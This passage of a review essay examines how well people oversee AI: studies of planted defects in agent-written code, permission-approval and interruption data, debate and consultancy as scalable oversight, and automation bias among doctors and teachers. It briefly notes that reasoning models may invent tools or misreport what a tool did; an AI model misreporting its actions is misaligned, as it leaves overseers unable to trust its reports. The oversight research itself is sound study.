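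These benchmarks test AI systems on their own, so they can't show how many of those errors a junior analyst would catch, or how many sound decisions the analyst would overturn. There is little other evidence on this. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies of AI in investigations and intelligence work based on public information. They describe evaluation by human analysts as "largely absent" and verification as underexplored. Yet they conclude that the most defensible arrangement for now is for AI to help with collection and triage while analysts remain responsible for verification, the part of the work with the least evidence about how well people do it.

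A centre could measure this by planting recorded attacks among the alerts its agent has closed, then counting how many attacks and how many harmless alerts its junior analysts reopen. Timing the reviews would also show whether AI triage saves any work once the checking is counted.

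## Checking the finished work of an AI agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 36 people checked an AI agent's finished work by planting errors in code the agent wrote for them. They missed most of the hidden errors, usually while feeling confident, but did much better in a second round.

### The missing refunds

All the participants knew at least basic Python. Six rated themselves as beginners who could write simple scripts, 23 as intermediate and 7 as advanced. Each did six short programming tasks with the agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct on one task, was visibly broken on another and had a hidden defect on the third.

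Participants had to run a set of automatic checks and get a pass before handing in a task. The visibly broken code failed the checks, with a comment explaining why, but the silently defective code passed. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

In one task, the code had to calculate what each member owed from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so a member charged €40 and then refunded €40 would still be listed as owing €40. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Participants had to spot the mistake in the code, or test a charge with an equal refund and notice that the total wasn't zero.

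Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They fixed the refunds in 9 of 12 cases, but only 1 of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

### Where the checking broke down

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the automatic checks, but much of it could not have revealed the defect.

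| How the case ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested a specific requirement. Only five happened because the participant looked at the evidence without recognising it, which was the most common problem among the Berlin students who followed a false diagnosis. The Berlin students had learned which readings to check for each fault, whereas the programmers had to work out for themselves what could be wrong.

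One participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the code treated capital and small letters alike. They tried it and found the defect. Others asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests. That can work, but a pass means little to someone who doesn't know what the tests cover. The charity's clerk would have the same problem if the agent reported that every total reconciles.

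### From the first round to the second

Participants saw the results for their first three solutions before starting the second round. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). The improvement remained after the researchers allowed for differences between tasks (p = 0.009).

People did some extra checking in about 91% of cases in both rounds, but in the second round they aimed their checks better and understood the results better. They produced evidence of the defect in 57% of cases, up from 42%, and recognised it in 54%, up from 31%.

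No comparison group did both rounds without seeing any results, so the study cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. That suspicion made sense in an experiment where two-thirds of the agent's first attempts were faulty, but it could waste a lot of time in a job where very few are.

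The paper does not report how often people changed code that was already correct, so readers cannot calculate d′ or tell how far the criterion moved. Participants could not have fixed the refunds through suspicion alone, though, because they still had to find the error. The gain is encouraging for a single session, but participants still missed almost half of the defects in the second round, and two rounds are too few to show where the gain would level off.

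### Knowing Python and knowing agents

Beginners fixed 2 of 12 silent defects (16.7%), intermediate programmers fixed 39.1%, and advanced programmers fixed 8 of 14 (57.1%). The trend is statistically significant (p = 0.041), but the beginner and advanced percentages are based on few defects.

People who often gave AI agents multi-step tasks were not detectably better at fixing defects than people who seldom did. With 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from experience. Still, the result fits Anthropic's study of coding sessions, in which people who knew the subject better tended to succeed more.

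Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the work was right. For 34 (79%) of the 43 defects they failed to fix, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence on these tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 after they saw their first-round results.

People's sense of how thoroughly they had checked was more informative. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough for the one they fixed. A supervisor who feels they have checked less carefully than usual may therefore have good reason to check again. But participants gave these ratings after finishing each task, and finding an error probably makes people feel thorough.

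Participants also spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably distinguished the successes from the failures, so an employer could not use smart glasses or a fitness watch to tell who was checking well.

### After a visible failure

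When a silent defect came immediately after a visibly broken task, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9.1%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful, but that the effect may fade after one correct task.

The second figure comes from just six people, and one more fixed defect would have doubled it. Even if the 11 cases were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 41%. The difference between the two sequences only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046).

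A fading effect would not fully explain the numbers either. Participants fixed the silent defect 39% of the time when it came before the visible failure in a round. If the extra care had only worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. The Berlin students kept checking carefully for two hours after one false diagnosis, so a single success does not necessarily undo the lesson, at least for people who already know what to check.

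### A clearer record of the agent's work

Many agents keep a record of their steps, and a better display of that record might make errors easier to find. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a computer-use agent, which operates a web browser for a user. Each of its three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents.

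In the first study, one task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's price that it couldn't find. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

The second study compared three kinds of summary of the agent's work. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the figures are only roughly comparable. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a reasonable process and still make a mistake, such as copying the wrong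 price from a page.

For the third study, the researchers built a display that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant step and screenshot. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with a standard one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
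| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct judgments came from participants accepting right answers that others had rejected when using the standard display.

People seem to have found errors faster with the new display, although with so few participants even that could be chance. The rise in confidence is more worrying. The new display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had recorded as complete, even when the agent was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest these ticks may have contributed to the false confidence.

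### Shortcuts among experienced developers

Laboratory participants have little to lose if they approve faulty code. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, most of them daily. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviews were in July and August 2025, when the agents were much less capable than today's.

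Much of these developers' supervision happened before the agent wrote any code. They limited what it could do, for example by listing files it must not delete, agreed a plan with it and broke large jobs into small pieces. They rarely watched it work, perhaps because the small pieces took so little time. Afterwards they reviewed the result, usually with one or more of four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
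- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's explanation of it, for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent more when the subject was unfamiliar.

Anyone using the second shortcut would have missed every silent defect in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. The fourth is risky because people rely on the agent most where they are least able to judge its work. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit".

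These shortcuts can still be sensible. The developers said reviewing code they had not written was slow. They also said they had to review it all again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else. Some saved their effort for the work that mattered most. One read every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype meant only for a demonstration. The interviews can't show how many errors got through.

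### Grading instead of overseeing

People who know a job well may struggle to stop doing it themselves when they supervise an AI. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 people who had graded student work in computer science or psychology but had almost no experience of AI grading.

Each group received 41 student answers to each of two exercises, along with the points an AI had given each answer. The participants had 20 minutes to check the grading, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their points with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and one participant said the layout of the answers had made them fall back into old habits.

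Reflecting on the exercise, all four groups concluded that they should check only some of the answers. They suggested checking answers with no points or full points, and answers unlike the rest, where they expected the AI to do worse. One group suggested looking for students who had failed because the AI gave them too few points. Two groups designed a screen without an accept or reject button for each test, so that overseers would not feel they had to grade everything.

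The participants therefore needed only one session to see that overseeing is a different job from grading. Learning which answers to check would probably take longer. The participants were guessing where the AI was weak, and the workshops did not measure how many grading errors they caught. Checking only the answers of students who failed would also miss any students who had wrongly passed.

### Approvals and interruptions

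Usage records cover far more people than any of these studies. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with about 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, and it makes the rise in automatic approval look less like neglect. Some of the rise may also reflect users changing a setting they disliked, since Claude Code then required approval for each action by default.

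The records do not show whether experienced users catch a larger share of mistakes, because nobody knows how many mistakes the agents made. Suppose a new user's agent makes a mistake in 10% of turns and the user interrupts half of those, or 5% of all turns. With experience, the user takes on harder work, in which the agent makes a mistake in 30% of turns and the user interrupts 9% of all turns. The interruption rate has nearly doubled, but the share of mistakes the user catches has fallen from 50% to 30%. If the work had become easier or the agent better, the same rise in interruptions could mean that the user was catching a larger share.

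Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions and found that users made about 32% of them to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they had enough help to carry on alone. An interruption is useful only if the person understands what needs stopping. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that people can intervene effectively only if they know the system's limits, can see what it is doing and have real control over it.

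Requiring users to approve each action does not guarantee careful checking either. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code for Pro* (2026), users approved 97% of requests for permission to take an action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. The high approval rate does not by itself show that users were careless, because most of the requests were probably safe. Users may also have rejected plans as a matter of taste.

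The company therefore ran a test with a known right answer. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if people stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless.

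Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall comes from comparing different people at different points. The testers also worked in a test environment and might have taken more care on their own projects. Anthropic used the results to argue for its decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check. That check became the default on several plans in August 2026, so the approval habits in the February data are partly out of date.

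### Whether people will adapt

People learned to judge search results and autocomplete suggestions without formal courses, and they may learn to supervise agents in the same way. If so, today's poor results belong to a period of adjustment. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, discuss this objection to their view that supervising agents gradually weakens the abilities it requires.

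There are three replies to the argument that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. First, a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise. Judging one document takes much less effort than following a long plan as the agent carries it out. Second, people already report losing concentration and skill, and a study that recorded brain activity found reduced connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Third, agents are changing faster than people can adapt, and some improvements make errors worse. For example, work on stronger reasoning has made models more likely to invent tools or misreport what a tool did.

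The essay study provides little evidence about supervision, because writing with a model is a different task from checking an agent's work. The third reply also calls for caution, since a better agent may make fewer errors overall. But Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent.

The first reply identifies a real difference, but feedback may matter more than the effort involved. Someone who opens a useless search result usually finds out within seconds, while someone who approves code that ignores refunds may not find out until a customer complains, and may never connect the complaint with that approval. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* improved after the researchers showed them their results, but those who had used agents more before the study had no detectable advantage. This suggests that people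 can adapt if they learn what they missed, but that they may not learn this through ordinary use.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted failures, which they call canaries. If someone misses a canary, the organisation could give them a break, a different task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could use records of missed canaries for surveillance or performance reviews.

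## Using AI assistance to judge work beyond one's own knowledge

The programmers who knew Python best fixed the most silent defects, but an organisation can't always find a supervisor who knows the subject. Suppose the charity's agent applies a tax rule on mileage payments that the clerk has never heard of. The clerk could ask a second AI system whether the rule is right. That might make up for the missing knowledge, or it might leave the clerk trusting two systems without being able to check either.

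Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let a weaker judge reliably assess a stronger system. Researchers can't score a method on questions nobody can answer, so they recruit non-experts and use questions that experts or a source text can answer. The non-experts judge with some form of help, and the researchers count how often they are right. Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021. It is called "sandwiching" because the AI's ability lies between that of the non-experts and the experts.

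A better score with an AI assistant does not show that people have learned to judge the work themselves. The effect of assistance is a person's accuracy with the assistant minus their accuracy alone at the start. The effect of learning is their accuracy alone on new cases later minus their accuracy alone at the start, less whatever a similar person would have gained by practising without the assistant. Most experiments measure accuracy alone at the start and accuracy with the assistant, but not accuracy alone later.

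### Questioning the system

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggested a simpler explanation than people becoming good at questioning the model. Many may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. On factual questions, people who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to be right.

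That strategy can outscore both the person and the model working alone, even if the person has no skill at judging the model's answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 questions out of 100 and guesses among four options on the rest, for an average score of 47.5. If the model gets 75% right on any set of questions, the person can answer the 30 and accept the model's answers on the other 70, for a score of 30 + 0.75 × 70 = 82.5. The advantage over the model disappears once models answer those 30 questions correctly too.

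Recchia and colleagues therefore picked subjects that few participants would know. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. An older OpenAI model, when asked directly, got exactly three of each person's four questions right. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time, but not which questions it got wrong.

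Participants gave a first answer and then questioned the model, spending about seven minutes on each question. The instructions suggested tactics such as asking for specific facts first and presenting each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question. Before the conversation, half of the participants read two arguments written by AI, one for each answer.

Participants' accuracy rose substantially, from 55% to 71%, but remained below the model's 75% (p = 0.007), so they would have done better by accepting all of its answers.

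They rejected the model's original answer in 72 of the 192 cases where it was wrong (37.5%). The overall accuracy implies that they also rejected it in about 18% of the cases where it was right. That gives a d′ of about 0.6, which is poor, and a c of about 0.6, meaning they were reluctant to reject. These figures slightly overstate how well they judged the answers, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, they noticed that its responses were inconsistent or pieced together the answer from them.

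Reading both arguments made people less inclined to follow the model. On average, the odds they gave its answer rose about threefold, compared with fivefold for people who did not read the arguments. Those who read them were more accurate when the model was wrong (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned that comparison. But the arguments did not measurably improve people's ability to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones (p = 0.48). Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

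### Researching an answer already seen

Seven minutes without outside sources is a hard test, so for a second experiment the researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and let them use the internet. Each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they guessed first, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched it for about 20 minutes. They knew the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". As in the first experiment, 75% of GPT-4's answers were correct.

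Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. Freelancers with the list got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74% (p = 0.19). The list may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of its points were likely to help a non-expert.

Doing the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The same happened in a second wave of the experiment, which paid participants an extra $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour information that supports what one already believes. An answer usually contains several claims, and some will be true even if the conclusion is false. The clerk might look up the mileage rule, confirm the rate and the starting date, and never find out that it doesn't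 apply to bicycles.

Ten more people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. The best two got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the answers, while the worst two got 50% and 58%, lower than almost all of them. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have pulled scores towards 75%, the score for accepting every answer, which would help weak researchers and hold back strong ones. The comparison only suggests this, because the second group was small and people weren't assigned to it at random.

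### Judging a debate

Two AI systems can also argue for opposite answers while a person decides between them. The clerk would read one argument for applying the mileage rule and one against it. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, on the theory that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Experiments usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

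*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters as stand-ins for future AI. Nineteen people, mostly from a university debating team, took turns debating and judging questions about science-fiction stories. The judges had not read the stories, but the debaters could quote short passages. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate (78%) was no better than consultancy (80%).

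The judges had good conditions for learning, because they found out the right answer after every session and discussed their mistakes in group meetings. But the main results compare debate with consultancy, not the judges' early sessions with their later ones. The other judges probably had something to learn, since the two best were right in all 36 of their human debates. In a quarter of the wrong decisions, the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either side could reply. A simple rule would prevent such early endings, but missing a clear argument, which contributed to 38% of the wrong decisions, would be harder to fix.

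Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar questions with stronger AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their 21 judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. With debate, the judges did nearly as well as people who have read the stories, who score at least about 89%.

This is the clearest case of assistance working, but the researchers gave judges no feedback after the initial training, "to reduce learning effects". The judges had spent five weeks on smaller batches of questions before the main test, and their accuracy on finished debates between GPT-4 models stayed between 86% and 92% throughout. The questions and the debaters' instructions kept changing, so we can't tell from those figures whether anyone improved. The judges also had little room to improve, because their accuracy was at least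 86% from the start.

The debates probably helped the judges in large part through quotations, which gave them facts they lacked and could trust. Software marked each quotation as genuine if it matched the story, and 13 of the 16 judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

More recent experiments have used real-world topics that judges may already have opinions about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 and climate change did 4–10% better with debate than with consultancy. On COVID-19, accuracy improved by up to 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7% among sceptics.

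Carro, Mester and colleagues (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), while consultancy did not improve accuracy.

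Those percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 right answers from 92 people. The rise is probably real, but 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than chance, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 68%. Some of the judges may have dropped a false belief without learning the right answer.

Pooling judgments seemed to help more. When the researchers combined the votes of small groups, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing.

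Each person judged only one debate, so the experiment could not measure whether people improve with practice. But one group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, which is a small test of whether they learned anything about the topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing.

Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, because an adviser who is wrong half the time is no guide. Real assistants are usually right, and people who accept their answers do fairly well. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had helped human judges do better than they would by reading the answer a leading model actually preferred. Some newer work is moving away from human judges. For example, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats debate mainly as a way to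 score answers for training AI.

### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested different kinds of help with fact-checking. People recruited online, not selected for fact-checking skill, judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged the same sentences by searching the web, picking out quotations and reasoning about them. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with an average of 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among several people.

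People could still add something. The AI checked each sentence 50 times, and the share of usable results that agreed served as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gives

87.7% + (280 ÷ 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 89.3%

This beat both the AI alone (p = 0.012) and the people alone. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences, which probably inflates the result slightly.

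The method also misses many errors. The AI got about 236 sentences wrong, but only about 111 of those were among the 280. Nobody would check the other 125, because the AI was confident about them. A charity would run the same risk if it sent its clerk only the claims its agent was unsure about.

In the next round, nine groups of about 72 people saw different parts of the AI's output while they worked, and a tenth group had no help. The table shows some of the results for the doubtful sentences.

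| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Clearly worse than with no help |
| The same, plus the AI's confidence | 84% | Clearly worse than with no help |
| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | No reliable change | No reliable change |

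Showing the AI's verdict with its reasoning helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so it did not reliably improve accuracy overall. People relied on the AI too much despite an on-screen warning that it could be incorrect. Only the search results and quotations significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023). They gave people evidence to judge without supplying a conclusion, much as the verified quotations did in the debates about stories.

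The two opposing cases may have failed because people ignored them. Each case came with its own verdict and included no reply to the other.

### Accuracy without the assistant

Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of people, who by then had more practice. They got 82.7% of the full set of sentences right without help, up from 75.1% in the first round. The quotations no longer improved their judgment of the doubtful sentences (p = 0.647). Seeing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate than working alone (p = 0.004).

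This is the best evidence in these studies that non-specialists get better at judging without help. Practice is the most likely cause, but people were also working more slowly. They rated an average of about 13 sentences an hour in the last round, including the groups with help, compared with 25 in the first. The rounds also did not follow a fixed set of people, so weaker raters may have dropped out, just as weaker users may have stopped using Claude before becoming long-standing users.

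The comparison also doesn't show that the assistant caused the improvement, because it combines people who had worked with the assistant in between with people who had not. The pool may have improved simply by spending hours looking up facts.

Practice may also explain about half of the gain in one of the study's main results. The combined accuracy of people and AI was 91.3% when people saw quotations, compared with 89.3% when they had no help. But the people who saw quotations came from a later round, and in the last round the combination reached 90.3% even when people had no help.

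AI assistance can immediately raise a non-specialist's accuracy, especially when it provides facts they can check, but no experiment here shows that it leaves them better at judging without it. A proper test would give one group of clerks the assistant and feedback for a month, give another group only the feedback, and then have both check new claims without the assistant. If the group that had used the assistant did no better, the charity should treat it as a tool clerks need every day rather than as training.

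## Overriding a confident recommendation

A supervisor who notices a problem still has to act on it, often by overriding a recommendation that sounds confident. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study of breast imaging, trainee doctors assigned each case a standard risk category and separately decided how to manage the patient. They also saw an AI's risk estimate, which was sometimes wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. The reverse, a wrong category with the right management, happened in only 4.3% of evaluations (p = 0.003). The charity's clerk would be doing much the same if they remembered that two volunteers had shared a taxi but refused the claim anyway because the agent had marked it as a duplicate.

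### When to disagree

Overriding helps only if the supervisor is more likely to be right than the system. Suppose the clerk is right about a claim with probability p and the agent with probability a, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the chance that the clerk is right is

p(1 − a) ÷ [p(1 − a) + a(1 − p)]

If the clerk is right about 80% of claims and the agent about 90%, the clerk is right in only 31% of their disagreements and should usually defer to the agent. Overriding makes sense when the clerk's chance of being right about a claim is higher than the agent's. A clerk who clearly remembers the shared taxi might be 98% sure, and would then have about an 84% chance of being right if the agent disagreed. Overriding well therefore depends on knowing how sure to be in a particular case and how often the agent is right in cases like it.

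Some professionals already disagree with AI too much. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. A course that only made these radiologists more sceptical would probably make their decisions worse.

### Fifty mammograms

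In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The researchers simulated the AI, which let them decide when it would be wrong. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

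| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong AI suggestions, the inexperienced readers averaged between two and three correct ratings, and the very experienced readers between five and six. The inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow the AI when it overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

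Even the inexperienced readers must have rejected about 20% of the right suggestions, because they gave those mammograms the wrong rating. If every reader who rejected a wrong suggestion then chose the right category, the inexperienced readers rejected right and wrong suggestions equally often, which gives a d′ of about zero. The same calculation gives about 0.2 for the moderately experienced readers and 0.8 for the very experienced ones. These are minimum figures, because a reader could also reject a wrong suggestion and choose another wrong category.

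The readers had good reason to overestimate the AI. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but after that it was right only 70% of the time. A system with 70% accuracy from the start would get the first ten right less than 3% of the time. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a tool with a good record suddenly gets much worse. That test is harsh but not unrealistic for software that changes with every update.

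All 50 readings came with a suggestion, so there is no unaided score for comparison, and some of the drop could be due to harder images. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses rather than firm evidence.

### Experience and specialist training

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that does have an unaided comparison. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. The AI marked false aneurysms on some scans, and inexperienced readers called those scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones.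 With only nine readers, one expert unusually unwilling to follow the AI could have made a large difference.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, student radiographers' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points after incorrect AI feedback, compared with 4.8 points among all participants, including the students. Correct feedback raised the students' accuracy by 13.0 points. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), working with an AI lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter medical training, and by 10 points among physicians.

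Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which doctors' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred to the advice more. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, which quotes the same researcher, adds that users who did worst without the AI deferred to it most. This was partly reasonable, since people who are often wrong should defer more often, but it left them with little protection when the AI was wrong.

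None of this shows an employer how to produce such experience quickly, though specialist courses might help. In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, by Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, 210 nurses and doctors in Germany judged whether the skin around chronic wounds had softened from moisture. They assessed six photographs alone and then six with an AI's recommendation, which was wrong half the time. Nobody had told them that it could be wrong. Participants without certified training in wound care agreed with 45.8% of the wrong recommendations, while those with it agreed with 29.1%.

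Part of that gap reflects other differences between the two groups. Kücking and colleagues put the gap at 12.5 percentage points after accounting for profession, unaided accuracy and several other factors. People who did better on the first six photographs also resisted wrong recommendations better, which suggests that knowing the subject helped, not just being suspicious. However, people had chosen whether to take the wound-care course, and the published results don't include how often each group rejected correct recommendations.

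### Doctors trained in AI literacy

Wound-care training teaches the subject, while AI-literacy training, which most employers would think of offering first, teaches how the tool works and goes wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results of the trial mentioned earlier, in which 44 doctors took a 20-hour AI-literacy course and a random half then got ChatGPT advice with errors planted in three of six cases.

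The doctors, from several institutions in Pakistan, had 75 minutes for the six cases. About 70% of those in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Right main diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After adjustment, reasoning scores differed by 14.0 percentage points and accuracy on the main diagnosis by 18.3 points, both far too much to be chance. These averages cover all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the doctors got the main diagnosis right in about 62% of those. That would mean they resisted or avoided the bad advice more often than not, though some may never have looked at it.

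The trial had no untrained group to compare with that 62%. Untrained doctors might have scored 40%, which would make the course a success, or they might have done just as well. The trial also had no group without AI advice, so part of the difference between its groups may come from losing good advice rather than from being harmed by bad advice. Sánchez, too, treats findings from trials that lack the necessary comparison group as hypotheses. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another trial from Pakistan, also lacked an untrained group, because all 60 of its doctors had taken AI training.

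A better trial would randomly assign doctors to take the course immediately or later, then give both groups some cases with correct advice, some with incorrect advice and some with no advice. The cases without advice would show whether one group contained better doctors. The mix of correct and incorrect advice would show whether trained doctors had become better at telling the two apart or only more suspicious of all advice. Retesting them a few months later would show whether any benefit lasted.

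### A harsh mark from an AI

Teachers have years of practice at grading, so they should be good at overruling an AI grader. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece, who averaged nearly 20 years' experience. Each teacher saw one student's work with a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI, and then gave their own mark.

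The mark of 5 was always wrong. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, and others saw work that deserved 2. A list beside the work showed which of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out.

| Average distance from the fair mark | Mark from a colleague | Mark from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Original mark too harsh | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Original mark too lenient | 1.94 | 1.82 |

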